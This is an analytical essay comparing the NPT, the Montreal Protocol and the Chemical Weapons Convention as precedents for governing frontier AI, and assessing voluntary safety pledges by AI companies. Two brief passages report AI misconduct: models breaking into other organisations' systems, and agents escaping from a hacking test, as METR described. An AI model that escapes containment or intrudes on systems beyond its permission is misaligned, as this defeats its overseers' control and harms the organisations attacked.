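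North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and completed it in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. Article X allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore build up its nuclear industry as a member and leave when it is ready to make weapons. The parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), a published copy with a summary, does not include North Korea in its count of 188 parties.

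Historians disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. According to *The Nuclear Club*, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow asked a class of officers in May 1968 how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the bomb. Of those four, only India has. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts five countries that have developed them since, including South Africa, which later gave them up. It adds that the treaty's role in keeping the number low is debatable. West Germany and Japan also had American protection and might have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty.

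Russia has also reopened the 1960s bargain by claiming that NATO's nuclear sharing violates the treaty. Alberque used the negotiating record to reject that claim. The dispute shows that when governments settle a sensitive point in private, a later government can deny what its predecessor accepted.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The first important hold-outs were the companies that made CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the decisions of the largest, the American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger, but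 it fought regulation for a decade because the science was uncertain and the economic cost would be high.

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont specialists began a review and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs.

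DuPont later explained the second step as a voluntary response to the scientific consensus. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the company already had a commercial motive in 1986. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, leaving American producers with too much capacity and poor profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies could make them. But nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed a rule that bound its competitors too.

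It also expected a strict American law if there was no treaty. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that American producers preferred uniform international rules to domestic ones that would not bind their foreign rivals. Some observers have also pointed to DuPont's expiring patents, but company officials denied that this influenced them.

The two explanations are compatible. The science of the Antarctic hole was still unsettled in September 1986, so evidence alone can't explain the first step, but the speed of the second suggests that the panel's findings affected its timing. Afterwards, DuPont lobbied governments for a faster and stricter agreement (Smith, 1998). David Doniger, an environmental lawyer who had long pressed for deeper cuts, told the press that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all", according to the Los Angeles Times article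 *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), at least 11 parties had to ratify it before it could enter into force, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A group of small consumers therefore could not bring it into force.

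Members also had to restrict trade with non-members. They would stop importing CFCs from them within a year, and products containing CFCs later. From 1993, exports to non-members would count against the exporter's own allowance. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 would have a counted consumption of 80 tonnes if the buyer was a member and 100 if it was not. A non-member could avoid the import bans by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits.

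A country that joined late had to meet the same limits as the founders from the day it joined. Developing countries with low consumption were an exception and could delay each cut by ten years.

China and India still stayed out. The bans put little pressure on them because they could make their own CFCs, and DeSombre notes that producers outside the agreement could have formed their own trading bloc. In 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). Forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Both argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it.

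Their reasons differed in other ways. China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators to countries that were giving up CFCs, and its young environmental agency stood to gain money and authority from the change. India saw less to gain. Two-thirds of its CFC users were in small-scale and informal businesses that the government barely knew how to find. It also feared depending on foreign companies for chemicals it couldn't make, a dependence some Indian critics called green imperialism.

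The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 to offer the hold-outs better terms. The president of the meeting called finance and technology for developing countries a major task, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. Its governing committee had equal numbers from rich and developing countries, and decisions put to a vote needed a majority of each group, so neither group could spend the money over the other's objections.

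Technology transfer was harder to agree on, but after several days of heated negotiation, delegates found wording that satisfied both sides. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China announced it would join, and that a day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would recommend that India do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the delegates had rejected compulsory licensing and left the details of technology transfer vague, which protected DuPont and the other patent holders. China formally joined in 1991, the year the parties raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991), and India followed in 1992.

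Every UN member state eventually ratified the protocol, but not everyone complied. CFC smuggling grew so large in the 1990s that in some American ports CFCs were the most valuable contraband after narcotics. The fund also gave some countries a reason to expand production before asking for help. DeSombre reports that in 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons (ozone-destroying chemicals used in fire extinguishers) while building others to make more. The fund's committee then tightened its rules.

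Scholars still disagree about how much the trade bans and the fund each mattered. Barrett emphasises the threat to trade in his coalition model. DeSombre credits the fund with making universal membership possible, and Pfluger calls such side payments (benefits given in return for joining) the dominant factor for China and India. The bans gave countries that relied on CFC imports a good reason to join. The money mattered more to producers, though Pfluger thinks India also wanted to avoid the bans. Because both inducements were in place when China and India agreed, nobody can say for certain whether either would have been enough alone.

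### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. It also covers ordinary industry, because many useful chemicals can be made into weapons in a few steps. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains that chemical companies in member states must declare what they produce and give international inspectors access. The American chemical industry therefore had good reason to resist, and US ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

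The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) after helping to write it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, companies helped draft the rules on inspections and confidential information, and tested them in seven full inspections at chemical plants. The federation was campaigning for ratification, so its praise for the result should be read with some caution. But the industry's support was real. The federation's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists as supporters the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 companies had over 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, and the main pharmaceutical and biotechnology associations.

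Their main safeguard was managed access, rules for protecting secrets during inspections. It matters most in a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at short notice anywhere on another's territory. The hosts may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they have hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. For instance, a company that covers a secret reactor could let inspectors sample the reactor's waste.

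American companies would also have lost some trade if the United States had stayed out. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the American rules that carried out the treaty, summarises the limits on trade with non-members. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous, to non-members, and after 28 April 2000 they had to stop all trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them.

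Fred Webber, who headed the Chemical Manufacturers Association, warned senators that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. He put the industry's exports at $60 billion, so even a loss of $900 million would have been 1.5% of that. The possible loss was enough to make the industry lobby for a treaty it could accept, but the industry would probably have given up those sales rather than support one that exposed its secrets.

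A deadline brought the Chemical Weapons Convention to a vote in the US Senate. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came in October 1996, so it would start on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Countries that joined in time would help set up the new inspectorate. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day. Russia, Iran and Pakistan joined before the end of the year. They may have been waiting for the United States, although each also had its own reasons for delay.

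The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but limited inspections on its territory. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Other governments could cite these exceptions to justify their own. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

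Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but has not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed. Egypt has tied its position to Israel's refusal to join the NPT. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but international investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after joining.

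The main uncertainty about this case is how much any inducement mattered, because a government doesn't need much persuading to ban a weapon it no longer wants. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and armies had doubted their value since the First World War, when gas killed and injured huge numbers without deciding the outcome. The treaty also avoided the complaint made against the NPT, because it imposed the same ban on everyone. In a paper from the final negotiations, the Conference on Disarmament (1992) described the draft as "non-discriminatory" and without precedent.

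### The three sets of inducements

**What each treaty offered or threatened**

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new member gave up | The option of nuclear weapons, except for five states | CFCs and related chemicals, in stages | Chemical weapons, and some privacy for industry |
| Main reward | Help with civilian nuclear energy | Money and technology for switching | Continued trade in controlled chemicals |
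| Penalty for outsiders | Weak export rules, stricter from 1992 | Trade bans, phased in | Trade bans on two of three lists |
| Easier terms | First term of 25 years | Ten-year delay for developing countries | Managed access |
| Participation threshold | Three named states and 40 others | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | 65 states |
| Important late entrants | West Germany, Japan, France, China | China, India | United States, Russia |
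| Long-term hold-outs | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea left | None | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |

The Montreal Protocol had the fullest set of inducements and the best membership record. That doesn't prove the inducements were the cause, because the treaty also addressed the easiest problem. Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, whereas a state that gives up nuclear weapons may lose security that nothing else provides.

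### How well they fit frontier AI

DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. But if OpenAI or DeepSeek agreed not to train a more capable frontier model, it would have no obvious substitute of equal value to sell.

DeSombre disputes the usual premise of this objection, that substitutes for CFCs were already available. DuPont had stopped its research on most substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That same year, an industry association said satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Two years later, companies were selling competitive ones for electronics and food packaging. Maxwell and Briscoe stress that chemists had identified promising candidates by the early 1980s, but they agree that these couldn't compete until governments restricted CFCs. American taxes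 on the main CFCs also helped substitutes compete, rising from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995.

An AI framework that required safeguards could create demand in a similar way. If every model had to pass strict tests before release, a developer that could pass them more cheaply than its rivals would gain from the rule and might lobby for it, as DuPont did. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and profit-seeking firms "coalitions of the green and the greedy". This reasoning applies to testing and security but not to a cap on capability, because a company can't make up for a cap by selling safer models at the same capability level as everyone else.

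A limit on frontier training would also distribute costs differently from the limits on CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so their users could absorb an increase, and the few companies that made substitutes gained. A training limit would concentrate costs on a handful of powerful developers and spread benefits across the world. Maxwell and Briscoe saw the same pattern in climate policy and expected it to make agreement harder there.

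Side payments for AI would have to be much larger. By early 1999, rich countries had contributed about $847 million to the Multilateral Fund, less than half a percent of the $200 billion in AI investment that India alone was expecting. The comparison is rough, because the fund paid only the extra cost of switching. In 1990, China wanted money and technology that rich countries could give. Today China has leading AI developers of its own, and Washington is trying to withhold the advanced chips that China most wants from the United States.

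Pfluger concluded that other treaties are unlikely to repeat Montreal's success unless they combine clear, affordable side payments with a balanced threat of sanctions. An AI framework could offer poorer countries computing power or access to models as side payments. Threatening to withhold these from China has the same weakness as the CFC bans, which did little to a country that could make CFCs itself. Chinese companies already train their own models, and the threat weakens further as they learn to make more of their own chips.

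A different objection to the nuclear precedent is that plutonium is easier to control than an AI model's weights. The IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and only large plants can make it. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a country can't copy it as it could copy a model's weights.

People who still draw on the nuclear case usually answer that chips are the scarce material. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, many proposals regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, partly because computation is easier to monitor than a model's design. The review also notes the main difficulty, that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given model. The plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall in this way. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that now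 requires the threshold amount would require only an eighth of it after three years.

The review discusses a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. The Montreal Protocol is a working precedent for this. Two-thirds of its parties could tighten an existing limit, and the change would bind every party six months after notification, including those that had voted against it. The parties used this procedure to replace a plan to halve CFC consumption in industrial countries by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996.

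The protocol originally also required the majority to represent at least half of total consumption. If AI votes depended on shares of computing power, the United States and China together could block any change, and one of them might do so alone. This veto power would make the procedure easier for them to accept but less useful to everyone else.

Negotiators would need similar care in weighting the participation threshold. If the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and everyone else 10%, the United States alone would satisfy Montreal's two-thirds rule. To make the agreement depend on China as well, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 85% or name both countries as required parties, as the NPT did with three countries.

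The chemical weapons model has the opposite difficulty from the CFC one. States sacrificed little by giving up chemical weapons because their armies had little use for them, whereas the US and Chinese governments both expect AI to bring military and economic power. An agreement that banned only uses of AI that neither government wants, such as helping terrorists make a pathogen, would fit the precedent much better than one that limited the models themselves.

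The chemical treaty's inspections may carry over to AI more easily than its ban, since they allowed a huge industry to go on making dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compared nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, concluded that verification is essential and suggested that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. It credits part of the chemical treaty's effectiveness to the power to demand challenge inspections. No member used that power in 25 years, so its effect is hard to confirm, though an unused power can still deter cheating. Managed access shows that companies will accept inspectors if the companies help decide what the inspectors see. Whether anyone could prove something useful about a model without revealing its secrets is a separate technical question.

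Of the three treaties, the NPT comes closest to a bargain between rivals over a technology both prized, but it mainly limited other countries. Article VI committed the superpowers only to negotiate about their own arsenals, and their combined stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s. The NPT is therefore good evidence that the United States and China could agree to keep dangerous AI away from third parties, but weak evidence that they would restrain themselves. A treaty that mainly restricted other countries would also confirm the suspicion that some developing countries already have of AI safety.

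Defenders of the analogies use them more modestly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that borrows mechanisms from earlier ones, such as leaving the details of inspection out of the main text, as the NPT did. The paper's reasons for expecting the agreement to work are often specific to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* likewise describes proposals that combine parts of several institutions, including the IAEA and the climate science panel, without treating any one as a template. A Duke University summary of the ozone history also warns against dismissing that case as easy, since it looked difficult at the time.

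The choice of a base date, a mechanism worth borrowing, affects what hold-outs do while they wait. The Montreal Protocol measured industrial countries' cuts against 1986, the year before the signing, so a country couldn't earn a bigger allowance by producing more CFCs during the negotiations. Developing countries could instead use their average for 1995 to 1997, up to a cap, and DeSombre observed that some of the main producers among them increased their consumption in the meantime. If a framework on AI based each country's allowance on its computing power at some future date, every country would have a reason to build data centres as fast as it could before then. A past date would remove that reason, but it would also preserve the American lead in the allowances, much as the NPT's 1967 date preserved the position of five nuclear powers and shut India out.

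## Voluntary pledges by competing developers

Since 2023, rival AI developers have repeatedly signed the same voluntary safety pledges, usually at a government's invitation. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed four of the main ones between July 2023 and November 2026. Google signed three, and DeepSeek signed one, which a Chinese industry body had drawn up.

### Why companies sign, and why they decline

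Signing brings a company good publicity, and refusing can look bad once its rivals have signed. Suppose a company gains 2 from signing, loses 5 if it keeps the promise, and loses 4 if it is caught breaking it (illustrative figures again). If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the company will sign and ignore the pledge, because it expects to come out 1.2 ahead. It would lose 3 by signing and complying, and gain nothing by refusing.

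Closer scrutiny wouldn't make this company comply, because once the chance of getting caught passes 50%, it does better by not signing. But if complying reduced its payoff by only 1, the company would keep its promise whenever the chance of getting caught was above 25%. Closer scrutiny therefore improves compliance with promises that are easy to keep, but discourages companies from signing demanding ones.

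Vague promises are easy to keep. A company that has promised "appropriate" testing can decide for itself what is appropriate, but one that has promised to give outside testers 30 days with every new model has to delay a launch or visibly break its word.

Companies also sign to influence the rules that may follow. A developer that helps write a voluntary test will probably find a later compulsory version easier to pass. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that two months later the three companies were planning their own standards authority, modeled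 on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

A pledge can also bring a company closer to governments, which buy AI systems and sometimes invest in the companies that make them. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the developer Cohere shortly before both signed the Paris Call, as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* A company in Cohere's position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government, though nothing suggests the investment depended on the signature.

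Two months earlier, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had given one of the clearest reasons to stay out of such agreements. He objected to a few Silicon Valley companies "setting the bar" and making it harder for others to follow them, according to Narcity's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*. He was responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had asked the US government to loosen antitrust law so that developers could work together on safety. Gomez wanted more kinds of participants to have a say. His decision to sign the Paris Call was fairly consistent with that complaint, since its signatories included governments, researchers and smaller companies.

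Amodei's request points to a legal reason for caution. If five competitors agree to delay their next models, a competition authority may regard them as a cartel. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat an American company's broken public promise as deceiving consumers. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a statement of aims to a precise commitment, even if its engineers intend to fulfill that commitment completely.

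### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 have the most international list of signatories. The original 16 included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

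The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models throughout development and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other pledge with signatories in both the United States and China has gone as far.

But each company sets its own thresholds. One might stop when a model can help an amateur reproduce a known pathogen, and another only when it can help an expert design a new one. Both would be keeping the same promise, although the second could release a model that the first would have to withhold. The text encourages companies to consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments, but doesn't give any outsider the power to reject a threshold.

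The commitments also required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so before Seoul. The deadline seems to have influenced other companies, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in the days around the summit. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

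By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories and none Chinese. Zhipu had therefore signed the pledge without publishing a framework to explain what it meant by it. Signing also did not keep Zhipu off the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named companies. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025 on the grounds that it was helping to modernise China's military. Other Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that signing a safety pledge would not protect their access to chips.

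Governments had meant to use the Paris summit to build on the commitments. According to TVC News, they and the companies had agreed that the summit would define the levels of risk that required an international response. The summit did not define them. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that company safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them.

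The final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which Digital Watch published, only "notes" the voluntary commitments. Olson reported in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thought governments should have turned them into requirements to run safety tests and share the results.

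### The pledge by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that China's AI Industry Alliance had organised. They included most of the country's leading developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helps run the alliance.

The companies promised to test their models, set up teams to manage risk, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and support research on frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories also promised to publish thresholds and to stop if they couldn't stay below them.

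"Voluntary" means something different for these companies. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them with the authorities. A company that already does this gives up little by promising to test its models, and few would want to refuse a pledge backed by a ministry. The signatures are therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants from its developers than of what the developers would choose themselves.

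DeepSeek and Google have never signed the same pledge, but both have promised to test their models and manage the risks. Negotiators could base a common text on these shared promises without asking either company to adopt a document written for its rival.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and it provides for four layers of oversight, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Associated Press reported that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and that person may be the fourth layer.

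An outside auditor could help substantially, depending on who chooses it and what it can see. If a company hires its own auditor and keeps the findings private, the public learns only that an audit took place. An auditor required to report serious failures to the government would give the company much more reason to fix them.

The White House and leading AI companies made a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which may be the text of the accord or a companion to it. In October, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

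The companies may have accepted stronger terms than the accord's modest ones. Stan wrote that the developers had first wanted federal oversight and later turned to a body of their own. Trump opposed new regulation, so a voluntary accord was probably the most they could get from him that month. It also gave them the president's public endorsement when their models had been breaking into other organisations' systems.

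### The Paris Call

President Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 after a meeting of about 50 people, many of whom joined by video. The preamble to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the Seoul commitments and September's Call for Control as earlier work to build on. The signatories make three commitments.

Under the first pledge, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will draw on the work of the network of national testing institutes. They will also publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect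 them in a public repository.

The shared format may be the most useful part of the text. Each developer describes its tests in its own way, so a buyer can't easily tell whether one company's "high" risk is worse than another's "medium". With a shared format, buyers could compare these ratings and see which companies had left out a test.

Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to have ways of shutting the models down, and to strengthen their internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Companies may gain too, because a developer that knows its liability in advance can insure against it.

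Under the third commitment, the signatories will improve the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and will consider creating an international mechanism for it. ABC Color reports that governments also plan to give whistleblowers confidential channels to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profits also signed, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, and the French risk-assessment group SaferAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Others can still sign the text.

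The pledge is narrower than the number of signatories suggests. Black Forest Labs makes image models and Synthesia makes video avatars, for example, and neither competes with OpenAI to build the most capable general-purpose model. OpenAI and Anthropic are the signatories whose restraint matters most, but two of their strongest American competitors, Google and Meta, did not sign, nor did xAI or any Chinese developer.

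Several governments took part in the meeting without signing. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom among the participants, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but no representative of the European Union. Global News named Japan as an early endorser, but the other published lists of signatories don't include it.

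Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain wanted to take up AI during its G20 presidency. Bessent's presence suggests that Washington wanted to hear or influence the discussion without accepting a common framework, which would fit its repeated objections to global governance.

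All seven companies that the Élysée listed as attending the meeting signed. Most likely, companies settled their positions beforehand, and those that didn't intend to sign stayed away or weren't invited. BetaKit noted that Google and Meta were absent but gave no reason. Meta had declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI models in 2025, but Google had signed it, so a general dislike of European initiatives can't explain both absences.

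The promise of a shutdown mechanism may have put off developers that publish model weights, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Yet Mistral, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, which distributes them, both signed. They may understand the promise to cover only the systems they run themselves.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA wanted such limits most, having helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. If two signatories ran the same test and found that their models could take over a hospital's network, both would publish what they safely could under the Paris Call, but neither would have to delay its release.

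Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the Élysée's communiqué. A defender of the call could reasonably answer that governments need common tests before they can set a common limit, but the signatories haven't promised to agree on a limit once they have those tests.

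### How well companies keep their pledges

The best evidence comes from an older pledge, made at the White House in July 2023, in which seven American companies agreed to eight commitments, including outside testing and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and checked the public disclosures of all 16 companies against it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

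OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines and says nothing about it would score lower than one that publishes a fine security policy its staff ignore. Companies also have some reason to stay quiet about security, because details could help a thief. The scores still have some value, since a company could reveal that it had passed an outside audit without describing its defenses. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

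The average was also low because the signatories included Adobe, Salesforce and other companies that don't build frontier models, and the commitments didn't always make clear what such companies should do. A low average across all 16 companies is therefore weak evidence about the few whose models are most dangerous.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated the quality of twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul, using 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 52%, so unrealistic criteria can't entirely explain the low scores. But nearly half of the marks were for things no developer had yet promised. The researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and another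 group might have chosen other criteria.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index, on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. A panel of experts bases the grades on public documents and any questionnaire answers companies submit. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−.

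These grades suggest that signing predicts little by itself. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek hadn't, but both got a D. Anthropic had signed the same text as Meta and scored more than a full grade higher. The more careful companies were probably careful before they signed, since three of the top performers had written their frameworks before Seoul.

Even when outsiders can see what a company did, they may not be able to tell whether it broke a pledge. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments require companies to be open about their safety work but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides had an argument. A rule requiring the report on the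 day of release would have settled the dispute.

Scoring works best when a pledge requires something anyone can check, such as a published framework or a report by a certain date. It works much less well for what happens inside a company. OpenAI's 83% score measured what it had disclosed about its 2023 commitments, not whether its agents could escape from a hacking test three years later. METR could describe that escape because it had examined the agents' messages and reasoning, which were not in public documents.

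### Which terms attract signatures

**Selected companies and the pledges they signed, November 2026**

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Chinese alliance, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
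| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Companies readily promise to test their models, manage risks and publish a policy. They will even promise to stop developing a model, as long as they can decide when the promise applies. Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu agreed to those terms at the Seoul summit, but none of them signed the Paris Call.

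Google, Meta and xAI may have stayed out of the Paris Call more because of its host than its terms. The Call asks for independent evaluation and comparable public results, which make poor compliance easier to see. In the earlier example, this drives away a company that doesn't expect to comply. But all three companies signed the White House Accord, which also involves outside auditors. An American company has more to lose by refusing its own president than by refusing France's, and an accord in Washington carries no risk of later becoming an international rule that Washington opposes.

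None of the five pledges sets the same risk limit for every signatory, so there is no direct evidence of how many companies would accept a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits in November but did not say what the first should be. A common limit would burden whichever company reached it first, and that company's signature would also matter most.

A pledge could get closer to a common limit by asking companies to publish their own thresholds in the same format and on the same date. Outsiders could then see whose threshold was the loosest. Companies have already accepted each part of this separately. But a company with a strict threshold might loosen it after seeing how much more its rivals allowed themselves.

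## Binding rules and promises that depend on rivals

A developer that limits itself risks losing ground to a rival that doesn't. If a company is three months ahead of its closest competitor and delays its next model by six weeks, it keeps half its lead. If it is only one month ahead, the same delay lets the competitor overtake it and offer customers the better model and researchers the more advanced work. Governments will also start listening to the competitor.

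Restraint can sometimes help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic, which he runs, because of one of its responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in such practices once candidates told them so. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A good reputation might make up for the cost of an outside audit, but probably not for a long delay to a flagship model.

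A government can reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint by imposing the same limit on every company that sells in its market. Companies can also commit to limits on the condition that their rivals do the same, or agree on a limit together if competition law allows it.

### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

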